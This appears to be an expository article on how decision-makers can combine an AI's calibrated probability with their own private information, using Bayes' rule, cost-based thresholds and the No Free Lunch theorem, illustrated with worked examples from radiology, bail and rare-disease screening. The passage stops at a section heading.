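# Combining Algorithmic Predictions with Human Private Information in Classification

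## One case, a machine's score and a person's own information

Classification means deciding which group a case belongs to, for example whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a defendant will skip a court date. Professionals who make these decisions increasingly have an algorithm's probability to consult. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a risk assessment tool before trial, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). But a judge also has information from the hearing that the algorithm lacks. The problem is how to combine the algorithm's probability with the person's own information to make the fewest errors, or the least harmful ones.

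A radiologist is looking at a chest X-ray with an opacity, a pale patch where the lung should look dark. The patch could be fluid, pus or blood. An AI system has processed the same image and estimates the probability of pneumonia at, say, 0.6. The radiologist has also read the referral notes and knows whether the patient has had a persistent cough. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why a patient's history matters. The patch is probably pus from pneumonia, but if there's no cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the patch could be blood. An AI system that works only from images can't make that adjustment.

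Each case has a true class, positive or negative, which nobody can see when the decision is due. The AI score is the algorithm's probability that the case is positive. The private signal is everything else the person knows about the case. Part of it is contextual information, meaning facts the algorithm never receives, like the cough. The rest comes from the radiologist's own look at the X-ray, which the AI has also processed, so the private signal and the AI score contain some of the same information. The decision is whether to treat the case as positive, given both the score and the signal.

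### Odds and evidence

Suppose 1,000 patients come in for a chest X-ray and 200 of them have pneumonia. The base rate, the share of positive cases before anyone looks at any evidence, is 20%. The odds of pneumonia are 200 to 800, or 0.25.

Now suppose that 75% of the patients with pneumonia have a persistent cough, and 25% of the others do. The cough is then three times as probable in a positive case as in a negative one, and that 3 is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a very simple form in odds:

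odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a patient with a cough, the odds of pneumonia are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or 3 to 4. That is a probability of three sevenths, about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer, since 150 patients with pneumonia and 200 without it have a cough, and 150 out of 350 is about 43%. The absence of a cough is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 25% over 75%, or one third, which lowers the odds to 1 to 12 and the probability to about 8%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

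An AI score can replace the base rate as the starting point, but the cough's likelihood ratio may no longer be 3 once the score is known.

### What makes a score good

Starting from the AI score makes sense only if the score is calibrated, meaning that 70% of the cases scored 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for other scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI in joint replacement surgery, distinguishes four levels of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average score match the overall rate of positives, and the strongest requires that scores be right for every combination of patient characteristics. The definition used here is the third level, "moderate" calibration. According to the review, this level guarantees that decisions based on the score will do no harm, but several studies have evidence only for the first level while using language that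 fits a higher one.

An AI that gave every one of the 1,000 patients a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't distinguish any patient from another. The usual measure of how well scores distinguish cases is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

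Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examine the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, its AUROC was 0.91. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged. But doctors who took the reduced numbers as the true probabilities would advise even women at extreme risk against the more extensive operation. A high AUROC therefore shows that a score contains information, but not that anyone can act on the number as it stands.

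### Where to draw the line

To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to choose how high it must be before the radiologist acts. That threshold depends on how much harm a false positive (a negative case treated as positive) does compared with a false negative (a positive case that is missed).

Let *p* be the probability that the case is positive. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. Not acting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false negative. Acting is the cheaper choice when

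*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative

If a false positive costs half as much as a false negative, the odds have to exceed one half, which means the probability has to exceed one third. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) scales the two costs to add up to 1, so the best threshold for a calibrated score equals the cost of a false positive. With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) identifies with ordinary classification that ignores costs. If the score isn't calibrated, the threshold has to change. For example, if only a third of the cases an AI scores at 0.5 are positive, a doctor who wants to act at a probability of one third should act at a score of 0.5.

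Thresholds vary widely in practice. A common recommendation for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two) reasonable. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to keep a deceased donor's kidney in the normal order of offers or route it out of that order. In its reported results, wrongly taking a kidney out is treated as half as bad as wrongly leaving it in, so a kidney stays in only if the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

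Two radiologists can agree on the probability of pneumonia and still decide differently, without either having misread anything. They may weigh a missed pneumonia differently against a needless treatment. Anyone who wants to know how well people use an AI score therefore has to separate people's beliefs from the risks they're willing to accept.

The costs also settle how to grade a set of decisions. Accuracy, the share of cases decided correctly, is the obvious grade and often a bad one. For a rare condition, as *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026) points out, a model that declares every patient healthy has high accuracy and no clinical value. Decision loss is the expected cost of the wrong classifications, with each kind of error counted at its own cost. Here are three simple rules for the 1,000 patients, with a false negative costing 1 and a false positive costing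 0.5:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Decision loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 200 | 80% | 0.20 |
| Treat patients with a cough | 200 | 50 | 75% | 0.15 |
| Treat everybody | 800 | 0 | 20% | 0.40 |

Treating nobody gives the best accuracy, but treating only the patients who cough gives the lowest decision loss. The threshold rule also leads to treating only the patients who cough, since 43% is above one third and 8% is below it. Accuracy is equivalent to decision loss with both errors weighted equally, and Flores and colleagues doubt that this weighting fits many real decisions. For example, equal weighting would count a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release. Accuracy was still the most common measure in the papers they surveyed from two large 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and one on fairness in algorithms.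 More than half of those papers used it.

### Three ways to decide a case

The decision can be made in three ways. The AI can decide alone, by comparing its score with the threshold. The person can decide alone, without seeing the score. Or the person can see the score and then decide.

If a person combined the AI score and their private signal correctly, letting them decide with the score in view would be, on average, at least as accurate as either alternative. The performance of this ideal decision-maker is called the Bayesian benchmark, and other decision-makers are compared against it. The hope behind current practice is roughly to reach this benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act on their own. But a doctor's time costs money, so even with ideal doctors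 it might be worth letting the AI handle the cases where its prediction is nearly certain.

Real people may disregard the score, in which case showing it achieves nothing. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested the best job program for each unemployed client, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. People may also use the score but make less accurate predictions than the score alone. Melton found signs of this decades ago, using a formula on paper rather than an AI. Fourteen counselors predicted the first-year grades of 543 college freshmen after interviewing them for up to an hour, and a simple equation predicted the same grades from an aptitude test and high school rank. Eleven of the counselors were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were not significantly better. When the counselors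 knew the equation's prediction, their forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the equation, although the statistical evidence for that was borderline. Seeing the prediction did help the less accurate counselors, who caught up with the more accurate ones.

### From Meehl to the bail courts

Melton's study is one of 16 to 20 (depending on what counts) that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that started the modern argument. In all but one of them, statistical predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Later reviews agree, including a meta-analysis from 2000 of 136 comparisons, in which the formula was clearly better in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in fewer than 6%.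 Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that this was close to inevitable. If both sides get the same data and are graded on an average over many cases, the best possible prediction for any group of identical-looking cases depends only on how often that group turns out positive, and statistics is designed to find such rates. This argument doesn't cover a person who knows more than the formula, though knowing more doesn't guarantee better predictions. In one of Meehl's studies, the counselors had interviews, personality inventories and extra test scores on top of the two numbers in the equation, and they did no better. Meehl also recognized that private information can matter, and his example is still used. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about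 the leg will rightly drop the probability to nearly zero. Moving the odds from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 100 takes a likelihood ratio of 1/900, so this is very strong contextual information. Meehl still held that "always the actuary will have the final word," because clinicians who say "this one is different" are making a prediction, and someone can check how often they're right when they say it. If they still do worse than the table, he thought, they should follow the table.

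Business researchers were more hopeful about combining the two. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990), Blattberg and Hoch combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings, and the combination beat both the model and the manager in all five. On average it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two. They also assessed a simple rule that gives the model and the manager equal weight. The forecasts were of quantities, not yes-or-no classifications, and a formula combined them, so the result doesn't show that managers could have combined them in their heads. Many economists took up the subject with machine learning, and a landmark is the study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Judges decide whether to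 jail defendants before trial, in effect by predicting what the defendants would do if released. In one simulation, following an algorithm's predictions would have cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. To produce these figures, the study had to work around the fact that nobody observes what jailed defendants would have done if released. The figures also compare an algorithm's decisions with judges' decisions, so they don't show what a judge could achieve by using the algorithm's score. Agarwal and colleagues studied that question in radiology, with an experiment in which they controlled who saw the AI score and who saw the patient's history.

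## The correct way to combine the two

To judge how well radiologists use an AI score, researchers first have to work out what a radiologist with that score ought to conclude. Bayes' rule gives the answer. The radiologist starts from the odds of pneumonia given the private signal, and then treats the AI score as one more piece of evidence:

odds given both = odds given the private signal × likelihood ratio of the AI score, given the private signal

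A radiologist may have the same private signal, say a cough and a faint opacity, for many patients. If, among these patients, 60% of those with pneumonia and 20% of those without it have an AI score of 0.6, that score's likelihood ratio for them is 3. The same score could have a different ratio for patients with a different signal.

Agarwal and colleagues write the rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition:

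log-odds given both = log-odds given the private signal + log-likelihood ratio of the AI score, given the private signal

Evidence for pneumonia adds a positive number and evidence against it adds a negative one. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%.

The order doesn't matter, so a radiologist can also start from the odds in the AI score and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of the private signal among patients with that score. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses this order in a study of fact-checking. If the AI score is 0.6 and the private signal is a cough, the likelihood ratio is how many times more common coughs are among patients with that score who have pneumonia than among those who don't.

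### The same two reports, two different answers

Hardly anyone knows the likelihood ratio of a score for every possible private signal. The problem gets much easier under conditional independence, which means that once the true class is known, the private signal says nothing more about the AI score. The score then has the same likelihood ratio whatever the radiologist has seen, and it's easy to calculate. A calibrated score already includes the base rate, so its likelihood ratio is simply the factor by which it moves the odds away from the base rate:

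odds given both = odds given the private signal × odds from the AI score / base-rate odds

Suppose the base rate is 20%, the AI score is 0.6, and a radiologist who hasn't seen the score puts the probability at 40%. The base-rate odds are 1/4 and the odds from the score are 3/2, so the score's likelihood ratio is 6. Multiplying the radiologist's odds of 2/3 by 6 gives odds of 4, or a probability of 80%. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is −0.41 + 1.79 ≈ 1.39.

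The probabilities of 40% and 60% combine to 80%, higher than either, because both are well above the base rate of 20%. Each is therefore evidence for pneumonia, and independent evidence accumulates. Averaging the two would give 50%, less than the AI score alone.

Combining the two predictions can greatly change the estimated probability that someone has a rare disease. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, imagine a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability to only about 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two conditionally independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

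Suppose instead that the AI score already contains everything the radiologist knows. Perhaps both rely on the same X-ray, and the AI detects every feature the radiologist noticed and others besides. The radiologist's 40% then adds nothing, and the right answer is 60%. The rule still holds, but the likelihood ratio of the score given the private signal is now only 2.25, so the combined odds are 2/3 × 2.25 = 3/2, or 60%.

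Both answers can arise from the same 1,000 patients. Suppose the AI gives 200 of them a score of 0.6, and the radiologist, working alone, puts 400 of them at 40%:

| Group of patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score of 0.6 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Radiologist's probability of 40% | 160 | 240 | 40% |
| Both, if conditionally independent | 96 | 24 | 80% |
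| Both, if the AI score contains all the radiologist knows | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The first two rows are the same in either case, so the track records of the AI and the radiologist can't be used to tell whether the answer is 80% or 60%. The answer depends on which patients get both reports. With other patterns of agreement, the same two track records would allow any answer from 50% to 100%.

The difference can change the decision. If the threshold is two thirds, like the one for keeping a donated kidney in the normal order of offers, the decision-maker should act at 80% but not at 60%.

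### How realistic is independence?

If the radiologist and the AI are both good at detecting pneumonia, they'll often agree, because both tend to give high probabilities to patients who have it. Their predictions can still be conditionally independent, as long as they're unrelated among patients of the same class. For example, the healthy patients who worry the radiologist shouldn't tend to get higher AI scores than other healthy patients.

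In the radiology data, Agarwal and colleagues found that the probabilities radiologists gave without seeing the AI score rose with that score, both among cases that the diagnostic standard (the pooled judgement of five expert radiologists) counts as negative and among those it counts as positive. This is to be expected when the person and the AI examine the same image. The dependence between human and AI assessments seems weaker in fact-checking, where Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate a correlation of 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

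Independence may also become less realistic as AI improves. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine a formula for cases where the person gives only a label, such as "pneumonia", and no probability. It needs a record of how often the person uses each label for cases of each true class. Suppose a radiologist says "pneumonia" for 80% of the patients who have it and 30% of those who don't. With an AI score of 0.6, the formula gives

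0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%

This is the conditional-independence rule again, with 80% over 30% as the likelihood ratio of the label. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that as the AI gets closer to making the best possible use of its data, the independence assumption breaks down and the combined probability becomes more and more miscalibrated. This happens because a better AI picks up more of what the person noticed in the data. Experiments with people's classifications of images agreed with the theory. A hospital that upgrades its AI could therefore make this formula's results less well calibrated.

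### Why more information shouldn't hurt

The Bayesian benchmark is never below what the person or the AI achieves alone. This follows from a result by David Blackwell in the early 1950s. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls one signal more informative than another if it is at least as useful in every decision problem and from every starting belief. Most pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. An AI score and a radiologist's private signal usually can't, because each may be better for some decisions. But the two together are always more informative than either alone, since anyone who has both can ignore one.

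A person who correctly combines the AI score with their private signal is at least as accurate as someone who ignores the signal and always follows the AI. Suppose the AI score is *x*, and a false positive is as bad as a false negative. Someone who follows the AI will classify the case as positive if *x* is above one half, and will be right with probability *x*. If *x* is below one half, they will classify it as negative and be right with probability 1 − *x*. The accuracy of a person who combines correctly is therefore at least max(*x*, 1 − *x*) at score *x*.

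In the example, following the AI gives the right decision for 120 of the 200 patients with a score of 0.6. If the signals are conditionally independent, the radiologist puts 120 of the 200 at 40%. Of these, 96 have pneumonia, compared with 24 of the other 80. Treating only the first group is right for 96 + 56 = 152 patients, which raises accuracy from 60% to 76%. If the AI score contains everything the radiologist knows, accuracy stays at the floor of 60%.

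When false positives and false negatives carry different losses, the guarantee applies to decision loss instead of accuracy. If a false positive has a loss of 0.5 and a false negative a loss of 1, treating every patient whose score is 0.6 gives an average loss of 0.20 per patient. Under conditional independence, the correct rule reduces this to 0.18.

Researchers can use the floor to test whether people combine the two correctly, without observing anyone's private signal. If people who see an AI score of 0.95, and who care equally about both errors, are right in only 85% of such cases, they would have done better to copy the AI, so they aren't combining what they know correctly with the score.

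### When the guarantee fails

Blackwell's result assumes that the decision-maker updates correctly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how easily information can do harm when they don't. In one example, a person can decline a gamble and get nothing, or take it and win 20 if a certain state of the world holds but lose 30 if it doesn't. The gamble is worth taking only if the probability of that state is above 60%. The person starts at 50% and sees a signal that either rules the state out or raises its probability to 56.25%. Someone who updates correctly will decline either way. But someone who overreacts to the favorable signal and ends up at 62.5% will take the gamble and lose 1.875 on average each time, when without the signal they would have declined and lost nothing.

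Underreacting is less dangerous. Whitmeyer explains that if a person moves only part of the way from the starting belief to the correct one, information can't leave them worse off than having none. But they can still do worse with more information than with less. For example, when a signal should raise a person's belief from 50% to 75%, someone who always moves halfway reaches 62.5% and correctly accepts the gamble. If a finer signal splits the 75% cases into some at 62.5% and some at 87.5%, the halfway updater reaches only 56.25% in the weaker cases and declines a gamble worth taking. Their average gain falls from 5 to about 4.6, while a correct updater gets 5 with either signal.

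A person using an AI score can also err by misjudging how it relates to their own signal. Consider again the 200 patients with both reports, in the case where the AI score contains everything the radiologist knows. Suppose that a false positive carries a loss of 2 and a false negative a loss of 1, so treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above two thirds. Without the score, the radiologist estimates a 40% chance of disease and doesn't treat. With the score, the correct probability is 60%, still below the threshold, but a radiologist who wrongly assumes conditional independence gets 80% and treats all 200. The total loss is 160, because 80 healthy patients are treated, whereas treating no one would have given a loss of 120. Seeing the score therefore makes the outcome worse for these patients, even though the score is calibrated and informative and the radiologist's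 arithmetic is correct.

The guarantee also applies only to the decision-maker's own objective, so results can get worse by the standard of a hospital that weighs errors differently. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed pneumonia twice as bad as a needless treatment, and so treats any patient whose probability of pneumonia is above one third. There are 100 patients at 30%. Without an AI score, the radiologist treats none of them and misses 30 cases. The AI score then splits them into 50 patients at 40% and 50 at 20%. The radiologist treats the first 50, which leads to 30 needless treatments, and misses 10 cases among the rest. Errors rise from 30 to 40, but the radiologist's decision loss falls from 30 to 25, counting each missed case as 1 and each needless treatment as 0.5. A study that reported only accuracy would treat this as a failure to use the AI, even though the radiologist used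 it perfectly.

Using the information also has to take no time or effort. Reading and weighing a score takes time, which is wasted if the radiologist already knows everything in it.

Effort is a subtler problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky consider people who decide how hard to work on a case after they've seen the score. Suppose that, for a certain group of X-rays, a radiologist who reads carefully is right 85% of the time without the AI's score and would be right 88% of the time with it, while copying the AI gives 80%. A busy radiologist may decide that the extra 8 percentage points aren't worth ten minutes of careful reading. Accuracy then falls from 85% to 80% when the AI is introduced, although the radiologist is behaving rationally and has more time for other patients. Accuracy still doesn't fall below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), since copying the AI takes no effort, but a person with the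 score is no longer guaranteed to be at least as accurate as a person without it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people's effort depended so strongly on the AI that a less precise AI led to more accurate decisions overall.

### Calibration is not enough

Of all these conditions, correct beliefs are probably the hardest to meet. According to Amin and colleagues, combining the two correctly requires knowing the full joint distribution of the truth, the person's information and the AI's signal. In practice, the person has to know when the AI tends to agree with them, and which of the two is more likely to be right when they disagree. Calibration is a weaker condition that might be enough, because a calibrated party reports its own uncertainty accurately. If the radiologist and the AI are both calibrated, a simple rule, such as averaging the two probabilities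 or following whichever is further from 50%, might always be safe.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule exists. The smallest version of their construction needs only three kinds of patients. Here are nine patients who fit it:

| Number of patients | True class | AI score | Radiologist's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
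| 2 | Negative | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Positive | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1 | Positive | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AI and the radiologist are both calibrated. Six of the eight patients with an AI score of 0.75 are positive, and so is one of the three patients to whom the radiologist assigns a probability of one third. Every patient to whom either assigns a probability of 1 is positive.

With a threshold of one half, the AI alone classifies all nine as positive and makes two errors. The radiologist alone makes one error, missing the patient in the last row. Averaging the probabilities also classifies all nine as positive, because the average is above one half in every row, and so does following the more confident party. Both combinations therefore make two errors, the same as the AI and one more than the radiologist.

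If we add nine more patients with the radiologist's and the AI's numbers swapped, both parties are still calibrated. Each now makes three errors in 18 cases, but the combination makes four, so it has become worse than either alone.

The theorem extends this to every fixed rule for turning the probabilities into a classification. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if, in every population, it is at least as accurate as the less accurate party. This is a very low bar, since people collaborate to do better than that, but the only rules that meet it essentially always follow the same party. To prove this, they consider a rule that overrides the radiologist for some pair of reported probabilities. One can build a population in which every patient with that pair belongs to the class the rule didn't choose, and include other patients, about whom one party is certain, to keep both parties' probabilities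 calibrated. If the rule also overrides the AI for some other pair, one can build a second population in the same way. Mixing the two populations makes the rule less accurate than both parties.

This is consistent with Blackwell's result. Someone who knew how the reports go together in these 18 patients would make no errors, because every patient with one report of 0.75 and one of 0.33 is negative and everyone else is positive. Blackwell's decision-maker knows this pattern, whereas the rules in the theorem have to work without that knowledge. Each party's reports are calibrated on their own, but not once the other's report is taken into account. Patients with an AI score of 0.75 have a 75% chance of disease on average, but in this population they have no chance of it when the radiologist's report is 0.33.

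The one exception is when a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. That party is then always right, whatever the other party knows, so one party can safely make the decisions while the other overrides it only when certain. Meehl's broken-leg example comes close to this case.

Being nearly certain isn't enough. Suppose the AI gives 100 patients a score of 0.95, and five of them are healthy. If the radiologist considers only those five healthy, overruling the radiologist because of the score is wrong every time. Few probabilities in medicine are exactly 0 or 1, so the exception rarely applies in practice. A doctor who feels certain may also be overconfident, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

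### What extra assumptions can buy

The theorem covers the worst possible population and doesn't show how common bad populations are. Many methods combine predictions successfully, but Peng and colleagues argue that they rely either on independence or on learning how the predictions relate to each other. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a well-known example that relies on independence. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. We can't assume independent errors when an AI and a radiologist look at the same X-ray.

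The theorem is about classifications. If the task is only to state a probability, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth (counting a positive as 1 and a negative as 0), Peng and colleagues note that averaging is reliable. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, so the average can't be worse than the worse party. For the same 18 patients, the mean squared error is 0.120 for each party and 0.088 for the average, even though the average leads to more wrong classifications. For the two negative patients in the first row of the table, moving from the AI's 0.75 to 0.54 is a big improvement as a probability. But 0.54 is still above one half, so both patients are still misclassified, which is what matters to a doctor who has to either treat or not treat.

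Byun and Wilder (2026) are more hopeful in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They ask when a person can use an AI without risk even though they don't know exactly how closely its predictions track the truth. The person knows how accurate their own judgement is. They also know how the AI's predictions relate to that judgement, which they can easily find out by asking the AI for many predictions. The person wants a rule that is at least as good as their own judgement in every situation they consider possible, and better in some.

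Such a rule exists if the AI's predictions are related to the truth by at least some minimum amount and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. If the correlation is negative, for example, the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high. The person first works out what they would expect the AI to predict, given their own judgement, and subtracts that from its actual prediction to get the surprise. They then move their forecast in the direction of the surprise, but to be cautious, they move it only as far as would be justified if the AI were as weak as they think it could be.

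For yes-or-no decisions, the method becomes a rule for when to overrule a person's judgement. Byun and Wilder give the example of a scientist deciding whether an experiment is worth its cost. The scientist calculates pessimistic and optimistic bounds on the chance of success, and changes their original decision only if the bounds show that the change is right in every situation they consider possible. The method avoids the No Free Lunch theorem because it rules out many of the populations on which the theorem depends.

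If the errors are positively correlated, there is much less room. In Byun and Wilder's model, where the quantities follow normal distributions and the task is to forecast a number, a safe improvement by this method is possible only if

shared error < AI's minimum relation to the truth × share of the person's signal that is noise

Here "shared error" is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, the "relation to the truth" is also a covariance, and the last term is the share of the variance in the person's signal that is noise. Suppose the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.4. If half of the variance in the person's signal is noise, the shared error has to be below 0.2. If only a tenth is noise, it has to be below 0.04. The better the person's signal is, the less shared error they can tolerate before the AI becomes unsafe to use. When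 the condition holds, it's partly because the person's signal is weak, which Byun and Wilder see as a step towards automation.

Real human and AI errors seem to be positively correlated, which is the difficult case. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, on questions about future events and on the results of 43 social science experiments. In the basic setup, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 for the events and 0.22 for the experiments. Some correlation is hard to avoid, since an event that surprises everybody adds the same error to both forecasts. The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the model's reasoning differ from people's. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, falling to −0.34 when the prompt asked for contrarian reasoning about the experiments.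 The cautious rule then cut the mean squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049, a small gain. For the events, the rule gained almost nothing with any prompt. These numbers come from a language model's forecasts and don't carry over to X-rays, but two readers of the same X-ray also have a reason to make the same mistakes, since they see the same image.

### Learning the rule from past cases

The remaining option is to learn from past cases how to combine the two reports. Each case must include the AI score, the probability the person gave before seeing it, and the true class or the best available stand-in for it. A statistician can then regress the class on both reports.

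The simplest tool is logistic regression with both reports entered as log-odds. It predicts the log-odds of a positive case as a constant plus a weight times each report. If the reports are calibrated and conditionally independent, each weight is 1, and the constant subtracts the base-rate log-odds that both reports include. If the AI score contains everything the person knows, the AI's weight is 1 and the person's is 0. In the example with reports of 60% and 40%, the regression would give 80% in one population and 60% in the other, without anyone having to assume which answer was right.

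Agarwal and colleagues use a logistic regression of this kind for their basic estimate of what a radiologist and the AI could achieve together, with the diagnostic standard in place of the truth. To study how radiologists should update, they use boosted trees, a machine learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Trees allow the weight of one report to depend on the other. For example, an AI score of 0.6 might change the combined prediction a lot when the radiologist is unsure and very little when the radiologist is confident. They train a separate model for each condition. The inputs are the radiologist's probabilities and the AI's scores for all the conditions, along with the radiologist's identity, since a 40% from one radiologist may be more informative than a 40% from another.

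A rule estimated this way is specific to the AI and the people who produced the data. If the AI improves or the radiologists start to receive different information, the old weights may be wrong.

A single probability also doesn't show what evidence it is based on. Two radiologists may both report 40%, one because of a faint shadow on the X-ray that the AI has already taken into account, and the other because of the patient's cough, which was not in the AI's data. The correct combined probabilities for the two patients are different, but a regression on only the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities has to treat the two reports the same way. Partly for this reason, Agarwal and colleagues include the radiologist's probabilities for the other conditions. They have to assume that, once the true class is known, these probabilities account for everything the radiologist's signal and the AI score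 have in common.

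## How much a person's private information adds

A radiologist's probability can differ from the AI score because the radiologist has contextual information, such as the patient's cough. It can also differ because the radiologist has read the same X-ray better and noticed a pattern the AI missed. Or the difference may be noise, perhaps because the radiologist is tired. Of these, only contextual information and better reading can improve on the AI score.

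Noise affects serious decisions. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues cite Eren and Mocan's finding that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by Louisiana State University's football team.

There is also evidence that people can find information in the data that algorithms miss. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared algorithms with radiologists who saw only the chest X-ray and had no contextual information. The radiologists were no better on average than the algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. But in a group of nearly 30% of the patients, whom the algorithms couldn't tell apart, the radiologists' readings could still improve the predictions. A better algorithm might eventually detect what these radiologists saw, but it couldn't detect a symptom, such as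 a cough, that leaves no mark on the image.

People and machines may also have different objectives. Rastogi and colleagues include this difference in their classification, which Ferrario (2026) summarizes in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Different objectives change the threshold for acting but add no information about the case.

### What a signal is worth

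Amin and colleagues define the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from it, compared with making the same decision in every case:

value of a signal = lowest possible loss without it − lowest possible loss with it

For the 1,000 patients with a 20% rate of pneumonia, the best uniform decision was to treat nobody, with a loss of 0.20 per patient. Knowing who had a cough reduced the loss to 0.15, so that information was worth 0.05 per patient.

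The marginal value of a signal is what it adds for someone who already has another one:

marginal value of the private signal = value of both together − value of the AI score alone

Among the 200 patients with an AI score of 0.6, a conditionally independent report from the radiologist reduced the loss from 0.20 to 0.18 per patient, so the report's marginal value was 0.02. When the AI score contained everything the radiologist knew, the report's marginal value was zero. Swapping the two signals in the formula gives the marginal value of the AI score to the radiologist.

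A signal that is weak alone can be valuable in combination with another. In Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example, 1,000 people in a population of a million are sick. The doctor and the AI each flag 700 of the sick people and 9,990 healthy ones, so one flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. Because the two flags are conditionally independent, 490 sick people and about 100 healthy ones get both, which raises the probability to 83.1%.

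Suppose treatment is worthwhile only when a patient's risk is above 50%. Seeing just one of the flags then never changes a decision, so each flag alone has no value. A doctor who sees both flags treats the 590 people who have both. This leaves 510 missed cases and 100 needless treatments, compared with 1,000 missed cases if no one were treated, so having both flags prevents 390 errors.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is 1%, and one flag is enough to justify treatment. Here are the losses per million people, counting each needless treatment as 1:

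| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with no signal | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Loss with one party's flags | 1,000 | 39,690 |
| Loss with both parties' flags | 610 | 28,790 |
| Value of the AI alone | 0 | 59,310 |
| Marginal value of the AI to the doctor | 390 | 10,900 |

At the 50% threshold, the AI is useful only to someone who also has the doctor's flags. At the 1% threshold, it is worth much less to the doctor than to someone without those flags, because the flags already prevent most of the loss. The accuracy of the two parties and the independence of their flags are the same in both columns. If the AI flagged exactly the people the doctor flags, it would add nothing to the doctor's flags at either threshold.

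A hospital that chooses an AI by accuracy alone may therefore choose the wrong one. Amin and colleagues point out that an AI can improve by getting better at things the doctor already knows, which makes it more valuable on its own but helps the doctor little.

### Measuring overlap

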